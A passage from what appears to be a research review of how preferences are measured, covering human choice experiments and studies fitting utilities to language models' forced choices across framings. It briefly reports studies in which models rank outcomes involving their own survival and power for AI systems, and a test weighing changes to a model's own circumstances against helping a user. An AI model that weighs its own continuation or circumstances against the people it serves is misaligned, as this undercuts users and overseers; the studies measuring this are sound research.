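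Halevy and colleagues did not need a price because they worked out what complete preferences would allow. In their experiment, 218 students at the University of Toronto bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. They could choose the left shape or the right one, or have one picked at random. They also compared each bet with lotteries that offered the same prize at known odds, and could name a range of odds within which they wanted a coin flip to decide between the two.

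Suppose a student names 45% to 55% for both shapes. Complete preferences cannot explain this, even if she likes mixing her options:

1. At 55%, she considers a coin toss between the lottery and the left bet at least as good as the lottery alone. The same is true of the right bet.
2. If she likes mixing, an even mix of those two coin tosses must also be at least as good as the lottery alone.
3. That mix gives her the lottery half the time, and each bet a quarter of the time.
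4. Exactly one shape is larger, so the two bets together win half the time. Her overall chance of winning is 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 50% = 52.5%.
5. She would therefore have to consider a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance of the same prize.

The students let chance choose between the two bets in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues could explain 32% of these cases by indifference and another 38% by complete preferences that favour mixing, but neither explanation fitted the remaining 30%. Halevy and colleagues consider this 30% a lower bound on incompleteness, because a student who could not compare the bets might still give answers that a complete preference could explain.

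Two of the pairs, one of squares and one of rectangles with almost the same areas, help to show when gaps arise. Students correctly picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But they gave exactly even odds in 50% of cases for the squares and 18% for the rectangles, and they gave a range of odds in 32% of cases for the squares and 54% for the rectangles. Squares differ only in size, while one rectangle can be taller and the other wider. So two comparisons can be equally hard to get right, but people are more likely to treat the one without a trade-off as a tie.

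However, one of the shapes was larger, and measuring them would have shown which. Opening Urn B would likewise have settled the question for Cettolin and Riedl's participants. These experiments concern gaps in preferences that come from not knowing the facts, which are hard to distinguish from preferences people have but haven't discovered. A respondent who knows everything about malaria and mammals could still be unable to compare A and B.

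### Uncertain facts and uncertain tastes

Nielsen and Rigotti tried to separate these sources by asking people directly. They recruited 639 Americans online to compare gambles on whether an online dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

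To give participants a reason to answer honestly, the researchers used each participant's rankings to estimate which gambles that person liked. An algorithm then chose between two other gambles for them, and some participants received the result. The algorithm ignored every "don't know" answer, so a participant who guessed instead risked distorting the estimate. Halevy and colleagues object that honesty isn't always the best strategy under this scheme, and that participants had no way to make the algorithm randomise for them.

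39% of participants said "don't know" at least once, but in only about 3% of all comparisons. They seem to have distinguished this answer from indifference, since 93% said that a gamble ranked exactly the same as itself and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also used the two answers for different pairs, and had more trouble ranking gambles that were less alike. With payoffs treated as coordinates, the pairs they couldn't rank were on average 6.3 units apart in one set of comparisons and 9.2 in the other, while the pairs they called equal were 4.7 and 6.0 units apart.

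Uncertainty about the word of the day doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the "don't know" answers. When the researchers gave about 300 new participants the exact odds, 37% still said "don't know" at least once. Participants must have been unsure how much risk they were willing to take.

Removing information did make a difference. The researchers hid some payoffs from another 200 people and wrote some of the other payoffs as long sums, and 76% said "don't know" at least once. But when two gambles each paid $14 in one case and different unknown amounts in the other, 51% called them equal and only 36% said they didn't know. Some may have reasoned that neither unknown amount was likely to be higher. Others may have used "the same" to mean that they had no reason to choose.

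#### The 98% figure

Participants also compared the same gambles when forced to choose. In 14% of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, they chose the other gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals could reveal gaps in their preferences that people don't know they have. Counting anyone who either reversed a preference or said "don't know", 98% of participants had incomplete preferences.

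This number is weak evidence of how common gaps are, because almost anyone who makes occasional mistakes will reverse at least once in so many comparisons. Someone with complete preferences who slips 5% of the time has a 90% chance of at least one reversal in 45 comparisons (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't tell gaps from random choice here. They do show that people tended to reverse on the same pairs that others couldn't rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80, but noise would also cause the most reversals on the hardest pairs.

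Forcing people to choose made their answers less consistent. Choices violated transitivity 4.0% of the time under forced choice, compared with 1.7% for strict preferences when all four answers were available. The 1.7% rises to 3.3% if it includes violations involving indifference. Of the violations under forced choice, 29% involved a pair that the participant had otherwise called equal or been unable to rank, compared with 22% of transitive choices. The missing answers can therefore explain only part of the inconsistency.

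### How common ties are

In theory, exact ties should be rare, since any small change in either option would break them. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants nevertheless reported indifference in about 4.5% of comparisons, more often than they reported being unable to rank the options.

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) studied ties by letting 138 people choose more than one option. Participants saw 50 sets of two to four options, drawn from six pairs of gift cards, each worth £20. Anyone who chose a whole set received a random item from it. Anyone who chose only part of a set could pick from that part later, and lost some money if they then wanted something else. Choosing everything was therefore risky for someone who preferred one item, but safe for someone who was indifferent.

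Participants chose both options in 16% of the pairs. Gerasimou found that 100 participants came reasonably close to maximising a utility function, meaning that removing at most 15 of their 50 choices would make the rest consistent with doing so. The best-fitting ranking for 83% of these participants contained at least one tie.

The design assumes complete preferences, but someone with a gap in her preferences might also choose both options because she has no reason to exclude either. If she did this consistently, her choices would sometimes violate transitivity. For example, she might choose both when offered A and B, both when offered A+ and B, but only A+ when offered A+ and A. Gaps could therefore explain some of the choices Gerasimou had to remove, though mistakes could too.

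### The small-improvement test under noise

As the noise model described earlier implies, forced choices barely register a slight improvement when two worlds are very dissimilar. Suppose an improvement to A raises an indifferent respondent's chance of choosing it from 50% to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, the questioner needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900

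independent choices. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.25 is the variance of a single choice between equally likely options, and 0.02 is the rise to be detected. The calculation assumes that the questioner already knows the original rate was exactly 50%. If not, she needs about 9,800 choices between A and B and another 9,800 between A+ and B.

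With only 100 choices, she would miss the change about 93% of the time, so the lack of a detectable difference after the improvement doesn't show that the respondent has a gap.

A larger improvement is easier to detect through noise, but it can hide a narrow gap. About 100 choices would be enough to detect an improvement that raised the rate from 50% to 64%. In the noise model, this would take an improvement of about 3.6 points at a dissimilarity of 10. If the respondent has a gap that closes once A improves by three points, that improvement would make her prefer A+, and the questioner would wrongly conclude that she had been indifferent.

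Pooling answers from thousands of people doesn't fully solve the problem. If every respondent firmly prefers one world or the other, a difference of one clinic may not change anyone's mind.

The questioner needs fewer answers if she asks for judgements instead of forced choices, since a respondent can say in a single answer that neither world is better. Philosophers have usually applied the test to their own intuitions, but in *Hard Cases of Comparison* (2017), Messerli and Reuter investigated empirically whether people distinguish hard cases from ties and whether hard cases lead to failures of transitivity.

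Even a direct judgement doesn't rule out noise. A respondent with complete preferences might say "neither" whenever the difference seems smaller than five points. If she values A and B equally, she will also say "neither" about A+ and B, because the clinic adds only one point. She can still tell that A+ is better than A, since that comparison involves no trade-off. Her answers will match those of someone whose preferences are incomplete.

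### From headsets to worlds

The experiments described so far in this section asked people to compare headsets, gift cards and small bets, not whole worlds. Most of the methods depended on giving people what they chose. Researchers cannot give a respondent World A if she picks it, or charge her a realistic price for postponing the end of malaria.

Concluding that people have gaps in their preferences between worlds is therefore an extrapolation. The results suggest that gaps would be more common between worlds, since participants had more difficulty when options were less alike or important details were missing, and A and B are very different and lack important details. But people may also have firm moral views about worlds, such as that human lives come first, which would let them answer quickly, while few people have a comparable principle for choosing headsets.

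A questioner can still borrow some of the methods by offering "equal" and "I don't know" as separate answers and asking anyone who doesn't know what would help them decide. A respondent who wants to know how malaria ended probably has a preference they haven't discovered, or at least one that depends on the facts. If a respondent has no further questions and still can't rank the worlds after either one improves, a gap in their preferences becomes more likely.

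### Refusing to trade

Some people object to the comparison itself. A respondent who is asked how many secure species would make up for one child's death from malaria may answer that no number would, or that nobody should ask. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca studied values that people say they will not trade for anything else, especially money. People who hold such values often treat the amount of harm as irrelevant, so they see destroying one species as just as wrong as destroying several.

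A refusal like this can have at least three meanings:

- Absolute priority: she ranks any world with fewer child deaths above any world with more, whatever happens to the mammals.
- Protest: she rejects the question, perhaps because answering would seem disrespectful, but she may have a ranking.
- A preferential gap: she has no preference between the child and some number of species, and isn't indifferent either.

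If the respondent gives saving a child absolute priority over saving species, her preferences can still be complete, because she can rank every pair of worlds by child deaths and use species only to break ties. But her preferences violate continuity, the axiom that makes sufficiently small risks acceptable. She must reject even a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of a child's death, however many species she could save by accepting it. If she accepts the risk, she is willing to make some trade-offs.

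Tetlock and colleagues, in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), give a reason to suspect that some refusals to answer are protests. Participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a large sum of money. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for long, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking longer. People who expect others to condemn them for considering a trade-off may refuse to answer even when they could make the comparison.

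In 2019, the organisation IDinsight surveyed low-income people in Ghana and Kenya about how charities should weigh saving lives against giving cash to poor families. A substantial share of respondents chose to save lives however much cash the alternative offered. Some may have given saving lives absolute priority, while others may have put a finite value on a life that was higher than the largest amount in the survey. Some may have been protesting against putting a price on life. Others may have been unable to compare the two programmes and fallen back on the rule that lives come first.

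Follow-up questions could help separate these explanations. Someone protesting against the mention of money might answer differently if the survey replaced the cash with school places or clinics. To test for absolute priority, the questioner could ask about a programme that reduces the risk of death by a tiny amount. A respondent with a gap in her preferences should be less willing than the others to say that the life-saving programme is better, provided the survey allows "can't say" as an answer.

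## Fitting utilities to the choices of language models

A language model can answer the same question about World A and World B thousands of times without getting tired, and its earlier answers don't affect later ones if each question starts a new conversation. Researchers have used this to collect far more forced choices between unlike outcomes than any person could give, and to fit a utility to each outcome. The utilities often fit the choices well, but researchers dispute what this shows about the model's preferences.

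### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They tested 23 language models, 18 of them with publicly available weights. The procedure has six steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes labelled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. It may answer only "A" or "B".
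2. Ask ten times, then swap the two outcomes and ask ten more times.
3. Record how often the model chose each outcome across both orders.
4. Fit a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome.
5. Pick more pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes with similar fitted means and few comparisons so far, and fit again. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so asking about all of them would be expensive.
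6. Use the fitted utilities to predict the model's choices on pairs left out of the fit.

The fit uses a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own independent noise:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Suppose a model chooses World A over World B ten times out of ten when A is listed first and seven times out of ten when A is listed second, which is 85% overall. Mean utilities of 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B, with a variance of 0.18 each, would fit this well, because the predicted rate of choosing A is Φ(0.6/0.6) = 84%.

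In the moderate utility model described earlier, the noise depends on how different the two options are. The model fitted here instead gives each outcome its own noise, so it can underestimate how often a small improvement will be chosen. If World A+ has a mean of 1.01 and the same variance as A, the formula predicts that a language model will choose A+ over A only 51% of the time, though A+ is plainly better. Assigning all the noise to B would fix this, but B would then be hard to distinguish from a slightly improved B. The problem matters little when comparing outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid, but it makes the fitted curve a poor guide to how a language model would respond to one extra clinic.

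### What counts as completeness

Mazeika and colleagues compared the models by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores had more decisive preferences and fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. For the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. Tossing a coin for each of the three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible results are cycles.

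Their measure of completeness is the average confidence with which a model chooses, after combining its answers for both orders of the options. A model that splits its answers 85 to 15 counts as more confident than one that splits them 60 to 40. But their own definition of completeness also allows indifference. An agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences but would get the lowest possible score, while the highest would go to an agent that can't compare two outcomes but always defaults to the one about people.

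Mazeika and colleagues call the measure a proxy and accept that decisive preferences could still be random. The low rate of cycles and the accurate predictions are therefore better evidence of coherence. But accuracy measures only whether the fit correctly predicts which outcome the model chose more often. If the fit predicts that the model will choose an outcome 55% of the time and the model chose it 95% of the time, the prediction still counts as correct.

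### The case for underlying values

The models answered each question separately, so nothing in the procedure forced their answers to fit together. Mazeika and colleagues argue that such coherence would be surprising if the models were only repeating scattered opinions from their training data. They support this with several further results:

- The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same across seven languages, and after changes to the punctuation, the wording of the question and the labels on the options.
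- A linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, could estimate the utility of an outcome from the model's processing of that outcome alone. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.
- In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This held even when the model had to infer the odds, as with the possible winners of an election.
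- Models valued some states for what they were likely to lead to, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the stated probabilities unrealistic.

The lottery result is especially hard to dismiss, because utilities could fit the choices between simple outcomes without it. The probe is also useful evidence, since it suggests that larger models represent something like an outcome's value even without a second outcome to compare it with.

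However, a model might have learned a stable picture of which outcomes people generally consider good, and base its answers on that. Larger models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Such a picture would still be coherent and could still guide what a model does, but it might not cover every pair. A model can learn from most texts that a kayak is better than an asteroid strike, but few texts compare malaria with endangered mammals. Step 5 of the procedure partly addresses this by concentrating on close pairs, but the model still has to pick one of the two.

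### Always picking the first option

Sometimes a model gives the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever outcome comes first. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000 it chose the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000 it chose the car, in both orders each time. On pairs where the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B".

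When a model picks option A whichever order the options are in, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference when a question doesn't allow the answer "equal". Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, which is how a utility model represents indifference. Their main evidence is that this averaging made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better for a wide range of models.

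Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models pairs of identical investment portfolios. Most models, including GPT-4o, strongly favoured one label. So if GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and a car, we should expect it to always answer "A". But it could give the same answers for two other reasons.

The first is position bias that hides a real preference. Suppose a model prefers the car by 1 unit of log-odds, so that it would choose the car 73% of the time if position didn't matter, but whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 4 units. The model will choose the car 99% of the time when it comes first and 5% when it comes second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference.

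Buchanan and Foster correct for position by averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. In this example, the log-odds of choosing the car are 1 + 4 = 5 when it comes first and 1 − 4 = −3 when it comes second. Their average is 1, which recovers the preference exactly if the bonus is the same in both orders. Twenty sampled answers would not be enough to measure such extreme odds, but researchers can often calculate them from a model's output probabilities.

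The other possible reason is a preferential gap. GPT-4o might have no preference between a car and any sum from $2,000 to $5,000, and answer "A" by default throughout that range. It would still choose the car over $1,000, and $10,000 over the car.

Averaging the two orders helps under all three explanations, so the improvement doesn't favour any of them, including indifference. If a researcher asks in only one order, a model that always answers "A" makes the first outcome look much better than the second, whatever the cause of its answer. Averaging removes this error, which is a good reason to ask in both orders.

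### What a small-improvement test would show

A researcher could raise the $3,000 slightly and ask again in both orders:

| Explanation for "always A" at $3,000 | Expected answer at $3,100 | Sums at which "always A" continues |
|---|---|---|
| Exact indifference, with "A" as the way to express it | The money, in both orders | Only $3,000 |
| Slight preference hidden by position bias | Probably still "A" | A range that depends on the strength of the bias |
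| Preferential gap | Probably still "A" | A range that depends on the width of the gap |

If GPT-4o still answered "A" at $3,100, the researcher would have to distinguish position bias from a gap, and could do so by measuring the bias in money. Suppose the model chooses $3,100 over $3,000 in both orders, so $100 is enough to overcome the bias. If the bias is equally strong when one option is a car, the model should answer "A" in both orders over a range of at most about $200. If it does so from $2,500 to $4,000, a fixed bias and a single utility scale can't explain the answers. The model might have a gap, or a complete ranking that it applies less reliably to unlike options.

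Detecting a small shift in a person's choices could take thousands of answers, by the previous section's estimate, but if a language model's probabilities are available, a researcher can see the shift after asking the question once with the options in each order. However, almost any change of wording alters the probabilities a little. A rise from 50% to 50.4% might be a response to the extra money or only to the new digits, so the researcher would need to compare it with the effect of wording changes that add no value.

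Mazeika and colleagues did not run this test, since their steps to $1,000 and $10,000 were large. Buchanan and Foster's continuity test is closer. They improved a portfolio in steps, from worse than a reference portfolio to better, and found that each of the twelve models switched its preference along the way. But a switch would also occur if a model had no preference over a range in the middle, and the test did not measure the width of any such range.

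### Completeness as answering within the menu

Buchanan and Foster tested seven models with public weights and five commercial ones. Each model had to choose an annual investment portfolio by giving a single letter. The portfolios had expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations, a measure of risk, of 10% to 55%. The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on several axioms, and some of the results were:

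| Model | Completeness | Treats identical options alike | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

The completeness score is only the probability that the model answers with one of the letters offered. Llama 3.1 (70B) scored lowest because it put about a quarter of its probability on other text, yet its choices were perfectly transitive. A model that had no preference and answered "A" anyway would score 1. So the score measures how well a model follows the answer format and can't detect a preferential gap.

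To test independence of irrelevant alternatives, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two. This should not affect the odds of choosing one of the original portfolios over the other. A score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three, for example from 60:40 to about 82:18. No model scored above 0.92, and GPT-4o's score of 0.301 means the odds changed by a factor of more than five.

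The models still ranked portfolios consistently. All twelve favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and all except Claude 4.5 Haiku scored at least 0.957 on transitivity. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. This is a problem for utilities fitted to choice probabilities, because the distances between those utilities depend on the strength of the preferences. The portfolios also differed in only two numbers, which makes them much easier to compare than A and B.

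### One ordering or several

A Thurstonian fit treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose instead that a model may draw on several rankings, each internally consistent. They tested seven models with public weights on four tasks. In two tasks, the models made judgements about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. In the other two, they answered factual questions about which of two American cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

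Their first test estimated how often choices would violate strong stochastic transitivity if they came from a single ranking with equal noise for every item. Violations were more frequent than this in nearly every case, even with the prompt and order held fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

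Chawla and colleagues present this as evidence against fits like the one in *Utility Engineering*, but that fit gives each outcome its own variance, which the test doesn't allow for. Suppose X, Y and Z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula predicts that a model will choose Y over Z 84% of the time but X over Z only 69%, which violates strong transitivity even though the means give a single ranking. The GPT-OSS cycle is a more serious problem because no Thurstonian fit can reproduce a true cycle. The outcome with the higher mean must be chosen more than half the time, whatever the variances are.

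Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. On each occasion, the model draws one ranking k with probability π_k and chooses according to it, except that with probability α_k it picks at random:

P(i chosen over j) = Σ_k π_k × [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × e^θ_ik / (e^θ_ik + e^θ_jk) ]

Here θ_ik is the score of item i in ranking k. The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. The effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to rankings the model rarely uses, varied widely. On the car dilemmas, it was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.57 for human respondents and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The DeepSeek figure is doubtful because it is close to the maximum of five, and in simulations the method recovered four rankings well but five less well.

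A model's choices can fit several rankings without the model having several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, though Denver is 19th. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They also acknowledge that the method can't separate multiple rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. Gemma 4 31B failed the first test on all four tasks, but fitting the mixture gave only one ranking on three of them, so something other than multiple rankings must explain some of the failures.

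### Moral values and the effect of averaging

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with reasoning turned off: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. It covered seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, a model read two situations that violated them and chose the morally worse one. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity, with the situations in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

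They then checked each set against three standards:

- In 36 of the 60 sets, the more frequent choice in every pair fitted a single ranking.
- In 8 sets, the model followed such a ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. Six of these sets came from GPT-5.2.
- In 13 sets, the probabilities could have come from some mixture of rankings.

The first result is much better than chance. If a model chose at random in each pair, only about 0.24% of sets of choices would fit a ranking of seven principles (7!/2²¹). But position bias could also produce a ranking. If the researchers always showed the principles in the same relative order, a model that always picked the first situation would fit a ranking perfectly, and that ranking would reverse when they reversed the order. Grok came close to this at one level of severity, where reversing the order moved physical care from the most serious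 violation to the second least serious. Across all five models, reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

The third result is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' finding that mixtures predict choices well, because the two studies use different standards. Wasson and colleagues asked whether a mixture could produce the probabilities exactly, and no mixture can produce patterns like the 90%, 90%, 60% one described earlier. A mixture can fail this test and still predict choices better than a single ranking does.

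Thurstonian models are also mixtures in this sense, since each draw of the random utilities ranks the options. So no Thurstonian model could fit the 47 failed sets exactly. The accuracy measure in *Utility Engineering* would miss many such failures because it does not account for how often a model made its usual choice.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across all levels of severity and both orders, the averaged choices of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. The four models' rankings were nearly the same, with physical care first and loyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's 12 individual sets of choices. Wasson and colleagues conclude that averaging had created a ranking that was not present in the choices.

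This gives reason for caution about the method of *Utility Engineering* but doesn't refute it. Mazeika and colleagues averaged answers about the same two outcomes, while Wasson and colleagues also averaged over different situations, in which a sensible respondent might rank the principles differently. A fairer test would average answers across the two orders separately at each level of severity, then compare the rankings. If the rankings still disagreed, position bias could not be the only cause.

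### A good fit does not show that a preference existed

A utility function would perfectly predict the choices of the respondent described earlier, who can't compare A with B but always picks the option about people. It would even give a number for how much better A is than B. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that forced comparisons record a decisive answer in the same way as an answer from someone who is undecided but has to choose.

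The coherence results rule out some kinds of gap. If the largest models resolved many gaps by choosing at random, their answers would be less decisive and contain more cycles. Gaps that a model resolves by a consistent rule would not show up in these results. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a risk aversion of 0.0045 and then estimated it at 0.00456 from the model's choices on new menus. This is good evidence that fitting can accurately recover a utility function when one exists, but the same procedure would also return a number for a model that was following a rule instead.

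Letting models answer "can't decide" may not solve the problem, because they may not use that answer even when it is correct. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models read a partial description of a person's preferences and compared bundles of goods on that person's behalf. The two models in one set of tests almost never answered "can't decide" when the description didn't settle the comparison, though they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. Rewriting the preferences in ordinary language didn't help.

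The training data may contribute to this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that the people whose judgements developers use to align AI systems generally have to state a preference too, and can't report that two options are incomparable. Whatever the cause, if a model is offered "can't decide" and never uses it, a researcher can't conclude that its preferences are complete without first showing that it uses that answer correctly in cases with a known preference gap.

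## Whether language models' rankings survive a change of context and predict behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues checked their fitted utilities by changing the language, the wording and the labels on the options, but they always asked the model which of two states of the world it preferred. Outside experiments, a model usually makes such judgements as part of another task, such as deciding whether a news article should lead with malaria or endangered mammals. If the utilities belong to the model and not just to one kind of question, they should stay much the same from task to task and help to predict what the model does.

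### The same choices in five settings

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether utilities stay the same when the task changes. It used 50 outcomes from six domains: human lives, animals, money, world events, power for AI systems, and the model's own survival. The five models were Llama 3.1 (8B), Llama 3.3 (70B), Qwen3 (30B), Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

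Each model compared all 1,225 pairs of outcomes in five settings. One setting gave only the question. In the others, the model was writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a script for a video blog. For these, the researchers named the task in a line before the options and told the model to reason within it in a line after them. The model could then write a few hundred words before choosing. It saw each pair 20 times per setting, 10 times in each order. The researchers fitted separate Thurstonian utilities for each setting, with "no change" fixed at zero.

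The rankings of all 50 outcomes were very similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. This figure ranged from 44% for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 70% for Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It is high partly because five settings make ten pairs, and a significant change in any one pair counts. Between any two settings, about 22% of outcomes changed rank significantly.

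Two rankings can have a correlation of 0.96 and still differ a lot in order. Fourteen of the 50 outcomes were about human lives, either saving one life or adding one year of life in one of seven world regions. If these 14 were adjacent in the ranking, completely reversing their order would still leave a correlation of 0.96 across all 50 outcomes, because each would stay in the same part of the list.

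### Which rankings move

Some domains were much more stable than others. These figures are averages over the five models:

| Domain | Average correlation between two settings, within the domain | Correlation between the two least similar settings | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lives | 0.88 | 0.71 | 2.9 places |
| Animals | 0.92 | 0.83 | 3.1 |
| The model's own survival | 0.94 | 0.84 | 2.7 |
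| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| Power for AI systems | 0.96 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.4 |

The size of the gap between utilities can explain much of this. Suppose a model gives curing Alzheimer's disease a utility of 3, saving a life in one region 1.00 and saving a life in another region 0.95. If a change of context raises or lowers each utility by up to 0.1, the cure will stay first, but the two lives may change places. World events include extremes such as nuclear war, so small shifts rarely change their order. Two outcomes about human lives may differ only in the region, so small shifts can reorder them more easily.

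Trhlik and colleagues propose instead that rankings shift most where the facts least determine the answer. The two explanations are hard to separate with these outcomes, because outcomes with an obvious order also tend to be far apart in value.

The pattern varied between models. Qwen3's rankings of human lives had a correlation of only 0.42 between its two least similar settings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's never fell below 0.96. Claude was less stable on money, because it gave debts more weight when writing for Reddit. Its ranking of human lives relative to outcomes in other domains also changed. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur, compared with two regions for the video script and none in the other settings. So even the order of outcomes from different domains can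 change when they are close in value.

Random variation is unlikely to explain these shifts. In a companion experiment, the same models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has cooler people or a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 (70B), changing the setting altered the choices significantly in 22 of 60 tests. Paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30 tests, and changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did so in 8 of 150. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about utilities, but the tests on the 50 outcomes also allowed for sampling error.

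### How much exchange rates vary

An exchange rate between outcomes can change even when their ranking doesn't, because it depends on how far apart their utilities are as well as their order. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in every setting and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. The figure was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 (8B), the most stable model, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least stable.

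For one pair in ten, the ratio of the two utilities varied at least 22-fold on average. These extreme cases are probably weak evidence about the models, because dividing by a utility near zero exaggerates small changes. For example, saving a life might have a utility of 2 in two settings, while receiving $1 has a utility of 0.10 in one and 0.02 in the other. The ratio would rise from 20 to 100, although the dollar's utility is close to zero in both settings.

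Measuring everything against a large sum of money avoids most of this problem. With $1 million or $100 million as the unit, the value of saving or extending a human life still varied by a factor of about 1.9 between settings. Noisier choices alone can't explain this, since they would shrink all the utilities by the same factor and leave their ratios unchanged.

### A question without context is also a framing

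The bare question was the second most unusual of the five settings, after Reddit. This suggests that it doesn't reveal a real view that the other four settings distort, since its answers might then be expected to fall near the middle of the range. The models' reasoning in response to the bare question was formal, closer to a school essay than to a video script, and more hedged than in any other setting. In the countries experiment, all five models were more favourable to rich Western countries and others in the Global North when given the bare question than they were on average.

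A bare question leaves out who is asking and why, much as the description of World A leaves out how malaria ended. A question with two options and nothing else looks like part of a survey or an exam, and a model may answer it as one. Himmelreich (2026) similarly argues in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* that no version of a moral dilemma prompt gives privileged access to a model's underlying disposition.

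He asked four OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person and saves five. GPT-4o was the least stable:

| Question | GPT-4o answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| "Should I pull the lever?", naming the problem without describing it | 14% |
| The same question with the scenario described | 100% |
| "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99% |

In 69% of its answers to the first question, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear verdict, so the low figure doesn't mean that it opposed pulling the lever. The third question also has a different meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. But describing the scenario raised the rate just as much without changing the question. Some of GPT-4o's answers did stay the same under every rewording. In a second dilemma, where saving the five requires pushing someone off a bridge, it never answered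 yes.

Himmelreich also found that answers can change when the prompt stays the same. GPT-4o answered yes to the first question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 but 14% of the time on 14 March, with the same model version and settings. He suspects that the systems OpenAI uses to run the model had changed. Researchers who compare two prompts on different days could mistake such a change for an effect of the wording.

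### Who is asking

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of how the model's choices depend on who asks. The model chose between two situations. In one, Anthropic would change the model's circumstances in a way it had previously suggested, such as letting it end conversations. In the other, the model would help a user in a minor way, such as saving them several hours of work.

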